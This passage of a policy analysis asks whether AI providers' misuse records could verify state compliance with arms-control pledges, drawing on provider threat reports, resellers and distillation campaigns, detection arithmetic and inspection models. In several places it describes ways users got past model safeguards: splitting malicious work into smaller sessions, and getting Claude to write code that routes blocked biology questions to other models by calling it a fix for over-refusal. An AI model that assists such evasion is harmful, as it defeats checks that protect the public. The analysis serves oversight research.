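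A verifier could reasonably have concluded from this that a coordinated campaign existed and that the user had inside knowledge of it, but could not have established how many people took part or who had authorised it.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further groups of accounts. The first probably belonged to a social media team at a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The second used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its operators belonged to. Such vocabulary is useful evidence, but a contractor who writes for the police every day would learn it too.

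In October 2026 status reports again exposed an operation, this time a Russian one that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark". The users mostly asked ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented persona.

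Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees seemed to believe they were doing honest research. An investigator who interviewed them would therefore have learned little about Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the accounts also revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

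### A month of research at state institutions

Most state use of hosted models is probably more routine than these cases. The closest thing to a published baseline is Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Anthropic found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the same work could serve peaceful or hostile purposes.

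Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 projects "some" refers to. If it was five, a verifier who treated every project at a state laboratory as a weapons project would have been wrong about the other 30. The sweep covered only activity that Anthropic had already associated with these institutions, so it can't show what share of their AI use the company saw. It also did not cover laboratories in friendly countries, so it can't show how common such work is there.

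The biological cases that Anthropic describes in detail show how hard it is to classify the rest. They include a reseller platform that served virologists with military ties, and a researcher on a national programme who redesigned toxins with computer models. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep descriptions of the materials vague. This suggests that the researcher was concealing something, though perhaps from academic competitors or a funding body. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

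The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows states to work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a verifier would have to establish the purpose of the research, which the researchers themselves may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If they had discussed their work honestly with a chatbot, even a complete log would have made the programme look more innocent than it was.

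### Which cases the public gets to see

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI likewise described its 2025 cases as a "limited snapshot" based on a selection of the accounts it had banned. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, including criminal ones, since it began publishing. Readers can infer very little from that count about how much misuse there is or how well OpenAI detects it, because the total number of networks is unknown.

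The choice of countries is a bigger problem for a verifier. Of the six conventional-weapons, procurement and intelligence cases in Anthropic's report, three concern China, two Russia and one Yemen. Anthropic isn't necessarily ignoring misuse by friendly states. Users in China and Russia have to evade its regional restrictions to use Claude at all, so their accounts break a rule whatever they do with them, and investigators have a reason to look. An American or allied ministry can buy access openly, and if its contract permits military work, the provider has no reason to write a threat report about that work. The published cases therefore can't show whether China uses hosted models for targeting more than the United States does.

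Anthropic linked an influence operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and arranged for neither speech to mention the Emirates. A file in the user's system listed senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work.

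In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian's report led Microsoft to open a review, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Microsoft (2025) searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's content. It found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including records of Azure storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services, and disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions.

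Microsoft's review suggests what a verifier could learn from a provider's business records and internal messages without seeing the customer's content. Microsoft could use them to corroborate parts of a specific allegation, but only after someone else had made it. Consumption figures couldn't show what the unit had asked the AI services to do. Lawfare reported that Israeli officials claimed the unit had expected the move and backed up its data beforehand.

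Providers also have interests in what they publish. OpenAI presents its reports as part of a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments. It was also a target of the activity described in its June 2026 report, because some of the fake accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. Anthropic's report accuses both state users and its Chinese competitors, and *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) opens with both sets of accusations. The biological chapter of Anthropic's report ends by arguing for data retention and vetted access, which Anthropic was already introducing for its own products.

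The providers' interests don't make their cases false. OpenAI published the hashtag and the names of the websites, so outsiders can check part of its Takaichi case, and Anthropic published technical indicators for many of its own cases. But a state accused on the basis of such a report would certainly point to those interests. Outsiders can't see the cases that a provider left out, so they can't easily answer the objection that it left out cases involving its friends.

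Even where the attribution is right, the user may not have been carrying out state policy. OpenAI thought its 2025 cases were consistent with individual use rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI increasingly lets individual government employees or contractors automate work that once needed teams of analysts (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Such individual use can still matter a great deal to the people under surveillance. But a verifier needs to distinguish a bureau's official use of a model from use that an officer hides from superiors, and prompts alone are often not enough to tell which it is.

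### What users disclose

These limits are serious, but the alternatives have limits too. Satellite images can show a launch site, but not that a procurement manager explained to a director how to evade export controls, or that a consultant in Mali removed a warrant check from a surveillance program. People tell a model these things because they want help, and they get better help if they explain what they are really doing. Even users who lie about their employer have little reason to falsify the documents they want the model to edit.

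On this basis, Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly have a view of real-world threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and will have it early enough to allow diplomacy or law enforcement. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

For intergovernmental bodies, the claim is plausible. A UN panel that examines a recovered missile learns about it after it has been built and usually fired, whereas Anthropic could watch engineers discuss a failed test on the same day. The claim is harder to assess for governments, because intelligence services seldom publish what they know. Others could certainly see some of the activity. Microsoft's researchers published a report in July 2026 on hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage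 group, and journalists had described an S2T surveillance product three years before Anthropic banned the account.

Providers also see much less of what happens after the conversation. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony prepared for the Emirati operation had reached its intended audience, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the Uyghur warning system. A verifier would need inspectors, intelligence or witnesses to learn what happened, but could use a provider's records to decide where to look.

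## How much state use of hosted models do providers miss?

Nobody knows what share of state use providers miss, because they can count the accounts they ban but not the ones they never notice. They miss some use because a contract lets the customer keep its text private, and some because the customer hides its identity. Both can happen when the model runs on the provider's own servers or a partner's, even if the state never uses an air-gapped network or downloaded weights.

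### Contracts that leave less to read

Under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results but usually not the text it would need to compare requests. If a planning officer asked about bridges on Monday, rail timetables on Tuesday and fuel depots on Thursday, a classifier would score each question separately, and Monday's text would be gone by Thursday.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule addresses this problem only for its strongest models. According to Anthropic, customers with zero-retention agreements can keep using earlier Claude models on the old terms, and some products built on Claude may pass the temporary exemption for Fable on to their own business customers. An earlier model is probably good enough for translating documents and drafting supply schedules.

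All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. This may partly reflect timing, since Fable 5 came out in June and the report covers December to August. Stricter safeguards probably also pushed some users towards weaker models. One researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work.

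The limited alerts OpenAI is introducing could recover some of the lost context, but a verifier would still need the text to find out what triggered an alert. The company was testing the alerts with early customers in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

When a model is also available through other companies' clouds, the evidence of a state's use can be split between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resale services that spread their traffic over many fraudulent accounts, some on Anthropic's API and some on third-party clouds. Anthropic and the cloud company might then each hold only part of the records, possibly too small a part to look worth investigating.

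### Resellers, false names and stolen accounts

When a state uses a reseller, the provider may see many customers as one. Anthropic found one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a complete grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block it because the application focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic could tell this customer's work from the rest, but anyone who treated the account as one person would have badly misread its activity.

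The reseller may have a hidden owner. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Resellers often save their customers' conversations, and some sell them to AI developers. A reseller may therefore hold a fuller record of a state's use than the provider does, and it has strong reasons to avoid a treaty inspector.

Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. In a criminal case that Anthropic investigated, attackers used one victim's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The name and payment details on that account would have been the victim's. If a state's operatives did the same, a verifier who relied on account details might accuse the wrong country.

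A user can also divide work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, used a rival American model to solve hacking challenges and Claude mainly to grade the answers.

Governments can combine some of this evidence. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on Chinese companies copying American models. It named six companies and covered Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. But the agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024, so the public account came almost two years after they began.

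### The platform for virologists

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in research on its ability to spread and escape the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request.

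The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts outside that service, where they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked by the classifiers. Anthropic may well have learned more from the developers' accounts than from the researchers'.

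Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, and notified governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers still had access to Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

The developers had also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other, more permissive models. Their test of the change failed if any question that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. If the change worked as intended, Anthropic would have received fewer flags while the research continued. A verifier who saw only the number of flags might have concluded that the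 ban had succeeded.

Anthropic did see some later documents from the chikungunya project, which Claude helped edit. They described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain, and Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic named neither the institutions nor the countries, so the people involved have had no public accusation to answer, and outsiders can't check the inference.

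### The Alibaba campaign

Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 in a copying campaign that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The aim was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and abilities copied this way can end up in models that anyone may download. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The 200 planning officers, at 20 requests each per working day, would need three years to match the campaign's busiest day.

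When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic had already described the campaign to US senators in a letter dated June 10. In it, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The later total is roughly 120 million higher, so either that many exchanges took place after June 5 or the first count was incomplete. Both explanations are discouraging for a verifier, because Anthropic either found the campaign and could not stop it for weeks, or missed much of some very heavy traffic.

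Lighter traffic is probably harder to find. Anthropic's counts for four of the copying campaigns give very different averages per account:

| Company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
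| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

The averages assume that traffic was spread evenly across accounts, which it probably wasn't. Even so, 850 exchanges a day is one every 100 seconds around the clock, while six a day is less than an ordinary office worker might send. Anthropic could not have found most of Moonshot's accounts by looking for heavy users. It had to find links between them, and a planning staff of 200 has far fewer links to find than a network of 5,000 accounts.

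Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.

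On September 9, the day before Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of the larger campaign in its report, China's commerce ministry responded to similar accusations from the US government. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. This response defends distillation in general but leaves open whether anyone used thousands of false accounts to carry it out.

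The campaign also does not establish that a state was using Claude. The US agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying campaigns, but a government can know about a company's activity without ordering it. The figures are better evidence of how many false accounts a well-funded organisation can keep open than of what governments do with hosted models.

### What a whole account adds

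Even when a provider finds the right account, it can seldom tell the user's purpose from a single request. An engineer could request a quote from a sensor supplier, a relative could ask for a translation of a friendly message from Arabic, and a commuter could ask about the route of a march in Vancouver.

Versions of all three appear in Anthropic's cases. The Moscow procurement manager described earlier used Claude to draft requests for quotes. A group in China trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria used it to translate their replies. A Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Other content in each account made the purpose clear, such as briefings on evading export controls, notes on which people seemed easiest to exploit, or daily reports on dissidents abroad.

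A single exchange can reveal little about how a model is being used, as one commercial fraud shows. A Chinese company used Claude to play invented people on dating apps, and over two weeks more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app.

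Reviewing a whole account can also reveal routine work. The contractor who monitored public opinion for Chinese government clients processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign articles a day and kept an operating manual with numbered versions. Anthropic took the volume as a sign of a bureaucracy at work, since few people would process that many articles out of personal interest. The order of requests helps too, because a user who asks for a list of sites, then ranks them, then asks how many aircraft each would need reveals much more than any one of those requests would alone.

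Dividing work into small pieces can help a user get past both a model's refusals and a reviewer. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions. A reviewer with the whole history might have put the pieces together if the provider had kept the text and the user's accounts could be linked.

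In some fields, even a user's whole history isn't enough to establish intent. After reading extensive work on venoms and toxins, Anthropic concluded that a provider can't reliably identify intent in highly technical research with both peaceful and hostile uses, and that it should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. Military planning presents the same difficulty, since a month of questions about foreign bridges could serve either an air strike or an aid convoy.

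### False alarms among 10 million accounts

Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of accounts, so providers have to use automated screening to choose which ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to state users doing something a treaty prohibits. If the screening flags 90% of those 100 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would involve the prohibited activity.

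Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take about 3,400 hours, or around two years of work for one person. A large provider could easily pay for that. But 20 minutes may not be enough to understand a month of somebody's work in another language, and a stranger would be reading the conversations of about 10,000 innocent customers.

The reviewers would make mistakes too. If they confirmed 90% of the prohibited accounts that reached them and wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent ones, the verifier would make 81 correct accusations and about 100 false ones. The real result could easily be worse, because the innocent accounts that fool a classifier, such as those of a bridge engineer or a defence journalist, are also the most likely to fool a person.

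The problem mostly disappears if the state declares its accounts. If the planning staff declared all 200 and 20 of them were breaking the pledge, the same automated screening would flag 18 of the 20. It would usually raise no false alarms, because only 180 innocent accounts could trigger one. Declaring accounts makes the records more useful only for the accounts on the list.

### Coverage of the planning staff

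A second calculation shows how the gaps combine. For a prohibited request, the chance of detection is roughly:

**share of prohibited use that is hosted × share of that use whose content is readable and kept × chance that review recognises it**

Resellers and false identities mainly reduce the last number, because reviewers have the text but don't know that it comes from a military staff. Zero data retention reduces the middle number. The percentages below are invented to show how the planning staff's choices would affect the result.

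| How the 200 officers work | Hosted | Readable and kept | Recognised | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly through openly held accounts on default terms | 90% | 90% | 50% | About 41% |
| Half of the readable use moves to zero retention | 90% | 45% | 50% | About 20% |
| Mostly through resellers | 90% | 90% | 10% | About 8% |
| Sensitive work moves off hosted models | 10% | 90% | 50% | About 5% |

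Because the formula multiplies the shares, improving one may raise the chance of detection very little. If the staff has moved its sensitive work off hosted models, perfect reviewers would raise that chance only from about 5% to 9%. If the staff uses resellers, identifying the customers behind them more reliably could help a great deal.

The shares have to be percentages of the prohibited requests rather than of all the staff's work, so invoices for hosted models can't be used to calculate the first share.

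Repeated violations don't necessarily give the verifier many more chances to detect one. If a single officer sends every prohibited request through the same reseller, and reviewers don't realise whose requests they are reading, the reviewers will probably miss every violation.

A provider could estimate how often its investigators recognise prohibited use by asking some of its staff to pose as military planners and counting how many the investigators find. It could also work out from its contracts how much of its traffic it can read. But it has no comparable way to measure how much of a state's prohibited use goes through hosted models, because the rest happens on machines it can't see.

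## Could a provider's records serve as evidence under a treaty?

Suppose one of the 200 planning officers has asked a hosted model to rank a rival's air bases for an opening strike, a classifier has flagged the exchange, and the provider still has the text. Before the text can count as evidence that the state broke its pledge, someone has to obtain it lawfully from the company and convince other governments that it is genuine, without revealing to other militaries how the company found it.

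The provider's own government could obtain the records and use them to check compliance, much as it uses satellite photographs. Providers could instead report to an international body, or inspectors could work inside the companies. Similar arrangements already exist for weapons, chemicals and banks, but they were not designed for conversations with a model.

### The provider's home government

Governments verify many arms agreements through national technical means, which are satellites, intercepts and other intelligence a state can gather without the other side's help. A country whose companies host popular models has another such source in those companies' records. If the planning staff were Chinese and the model American, the company's investigators might find the account and tell US officials, or officials might learn of it elsewhere and order the company to hand over the records. Intelligence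 analysts would compare the conversation with what they already knew about the unit. The US government would then decide whether to confront China privately, publish the evidence, or say nothing and continue reading the account's conversations.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing, and that unilateral methods reveal only its broad features, such as investment in chips and power. Hosted models are a partial exception, because the user sends the work to machines that a rival state's company controls.

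American law makes it fairly easy for the government to obtain a provider's records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications companies may disclose voluntarily, but it has exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent, and the government can compel disclosure with a warrant. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act so that agencies could make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. How either law applies to a chat with software is less clear, but the government would have plenty of legal arguments for obtaining a foreign officer's prompts.

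Convincing anybody else would be harder. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that documents member states had supplied about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The agency had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. A conversation with a model is easier to forge than a letter because it is only text, and the obvious copy to check it against is on the officer's computer, which belongs to the accused state.

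The home government could also mislead without forging anything. It might release the one exchange in which an officer mentions targets and withhold forty others that show it was a training exercise.

Washington could lose the source if it published enough to answer these doubts. If it released the full text with the time and account name, the planning staff would know which account had been exposed and could probably work out why. Anthropic faced a similar choice in the 2025 espionage case, and withheld the technical indicators that outsiders would have needed to check its attribution. The records are therefore likely to be more useful for helping a government decide where to look next than for proving a case in public.

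Some Cold War treaties protected intelligence gathering of this kind. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in agreements between two states. An equivalent clause for hosted models might forbid states from hiding their use behind resellers or false names. But Anthropic refuses customers under Chinese control, so Chinese planners couldn't use Claude openly even if a treaty required it. The US government and Anthropic would first have to accept a rival's armed forces as ordinary customers, which seems unlikely.

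### Who would report on Washington?

If the planning staff is American, the provider holds the same kinds of records, but the government best placed to obtain them is the one under suspicion. Section 702 doesn't allow agencies to target Americans, and even if it did, a US agency would be very unlikely to collect evidence against the Pentagon to give to China.

In principle, the company could inform the other party itself. The Stored Communications Act protects the content of messages from almost everyone, but it restricts the disclosure of account records only when the recipient is an American government body. In some circumstances, a company could therefore give billing and login data to a foreign inspector more freely than it could volunteer them to the FBI. A company with a Pentagon contract would be very unlikely to do so. The work may be classified, and cleared employees who disclosed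 it would risk prison. The government can also hurt a provider quickly, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed.

An employee might disclose a provider's records on their own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what AI developers and operators do. But US protections for people who report classified wrongdoing cover disclosures to inspectors general and Congress, not to a rival government or a treaty body.

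Chinese providers are in a similar position with Beijing. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so Beijing could ask Alibaba or DeepSeek about a foreign ministry that used their hosted models. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might count as neither, but a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on that and hand over a PLA planning staff's records without approval.

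| Whose planning staff | On an American hosted model | On a Chinese hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Washington decides what to disclose about itself | Beijing could obtain the records |
| China | Washington could obtain the records | Beijing decides what to disclose about itself |
| A country with no large provider of its own | Washington could obtain the records | Beijing could obtain the records |

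American and Chinese forces will presumably keep their most sensitive work off each other's services. The most exposed states are then those with no large provider of their own, such as Mali, where a consultant's use of Claude revealed the design of a surveillance system. Under a treaty that relied on providers' home governments, these states would be easier to monitor than the United States or China, the two powers whose agreement would matter most.

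The United States is less opaque than China, though. Anthropic objected publicly to the June directive while complying with it, and OpenAI published an account of its agreement with the Department of War. Chinese companies seldom do anything comparable. Beijing could therefore learn more about American military use from newspapers, courts and company statements than Washington could about Chinese use. American negotiators would probably cite this as a reason to seek more than voluntary openness.

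### Reports to an international body

A treaty could try to take the choice away from the home government. Each party would declare the accounts its armed forces hold and legally require its providers to report on them. Each provider would tell the treaty body, perhaps monthly, how many accounts and requests it had billed to each declared organisation, and would include any flagged exchanges that its reviewers thought might breach the agreement. The body would compare the reports with the declarations, ask the state about discrepancies, and refer anything unexplained to the other parties.

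The simplest comparison, between the accounts a state declares and the accounts the provider bills for, might be the most useful. If a state declared 200 accounts for its planning staff and the provider's invoices covered 260, the treaty's verification body could tell, without reading any prompts, that the state had left 60 accounts out of its declaration.

If a state declares its accounts, disclosure also becomes legally easier, because the state can consent to it as the customer. A treaty would help in Europe too, since EU privacy law generally recognises a foreign authority's demand for personal data only if an international agreement supports it. But an officer who opens an account in a false name has not consented to disclosure, and the account won't appear on the ministry's invoice.

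In outline, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, domestic law requires companies that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts to report to their own government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of plants, where they can check declared tonnages against tanks, pipes and sales records.

Numbers of accounts and requests are much like tonnages, so this part of the system could carry over to AI. Purposes are much harder to declare and check. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. If they read a planning staff's prompts, they would also have to judge intentions.

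Nuclear safeguards deal better with forged or missing records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares a state's declarations with what the agency's inspectors find and with other information, including open sources and what states volunteer about each other. A nuclear facility lists all its material by type, quantity and location, and the agency checks whether the amounts add up. Anyone who falsifies an entry has to make it agree with every other record of the same material.

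Provider logs can be roughly checked against invoices because API customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. The amount of text in the logs should match the amount billed, so anyone who deleted a long conversation would have to alter the invoice too. But the provider produces both records, and if the customer is the provider's own government, neither party has a reason to object to an altered invoice.

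The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises also kept their own military work out of IAEA safeguards, which they accept only on facilities they choose to offer. A pledge about military planning would have to cover the kind of work they excluded.

Some reporting could start without a treaty. Krawec proposes an AI version of the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which states tell the agency more than they have to, sometimes monthly instead of yearly. AI developers would report known misuse, among other things. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' willingness. Anthropic and OpenAI already do part of it in their threat reports, which anyone can collect and compare. But the published cases contain little about the companies' own government, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting doesn't replace external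 oversight.

Banks are in some ways a closer comparison, since they watch private customers for signs of a forbidden purpose. An American bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the Treasury's financial intelligence unit and may not tell the customer. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, and the unit can exchange information with its counterparts abroad. A similar law would require AI providers to report suspicious use, protect them from lawsuits for doing so, and forbid them from warning the suspect. OpenAI currently has to notify a customer before it withdraws zero data retention, which could alert a suspect.

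A bank's report only records a suspicion, though, and investigators may drop it. The exchange of reports between countries works because most governments want to catch money launderers, who are usually private criminals. Governments have no such common interest in exchanging reports about their own defence ministries.

The June 2026 proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make provider data part of a complete inspection system. It grew out of a two-day research sprint on arms control and AI in April. A new organisation modelled on the OPCW would run a Global AI Monitoring Network to collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, "cloud API patterns" and voluntary telemetry. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

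Unusual computing activity could also trigger an inspection automatically. The proposal includes this because states have historically not called for challenge inspections, which one party demands when it suspects another, if a great power backed the violator. Automatic triggers are an attractive way around this problem because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to approve an accusation.

But a trigger works only if the data arrive. The proposal borrows from the 337-facility network that monitors nuclear tests. A large underground explosion shakes instruments in many countries, so no single government can suppress the record. An API request is logged by only one company, or two if a cloud company is involved, and both may be subject to the same government. A provider that volunteered its telemetry could stop sharing it once its government's use became embarrassing. Andersson Sundén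 and colleagues also expect that individual states will keep control of some monitoring, including that of cloud APIs, so the home government would again decide whether to share the data.

Usage patterns may be ambiguous. A tenfold rise in requests from the planning staff would be an anomaly, but the staff could be preparing a war plan, running an annual exercise or responding to a flood. Someone would have to look at the content of the requests to find out which.

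### Inspectors inside the company

Inspectors who work inside the provider can search the original records instead of waiting for extracts. Suppose a treaty body sends a small team, and another party to the treaty asks whether any declared account was used to seek help with ranking targets between March and June. The team runs the search on the company's machines, reads the flagged exchanges there, and reports a count and a judgement but no text. The company and its government check the report for secrets before it leaves. The inspected state has to trust the inspectors, but it doesn't have to hand its plans to a rival. The inspectors can also study the company's detection methods without publishing them.

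Anthropic and OpenAI began a limited form of this in late 2026 by bringing in outside evaluators to examine their models and safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gave employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

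OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the accounts of METR's work, and the conditions that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

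| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | A few models, selected evaluations and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
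| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions limit the conclusions |

Redactions have already limited what outside evaluators could publish about an AI provider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

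An evaluator working inside a company can still disagree with it in public, as METR did when Anthropic hosted it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An accusation under a treaty would need more than a redacted report. If an inspector accused a state of breaking its pledge but the provider had removed most of the evidence, the state would deny the accusation and other governments could not check it. The treaty's parties would have to receive the full report through a confidential channel. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's executives but still part of OpenAI's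 governance.

Other restrictions would also cause problems under a treaty. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a home government would probably demand a similar exclusion for classified customers. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a similar rule, if an engineer told a treaty inspector that somebody had deleted a month of logs, the inspector couldn't report it unless the provider attested to it or the inspector found independent proof, perhaps in the remaining logs.

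The access has drawn criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the access in OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that outside researchers worried the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

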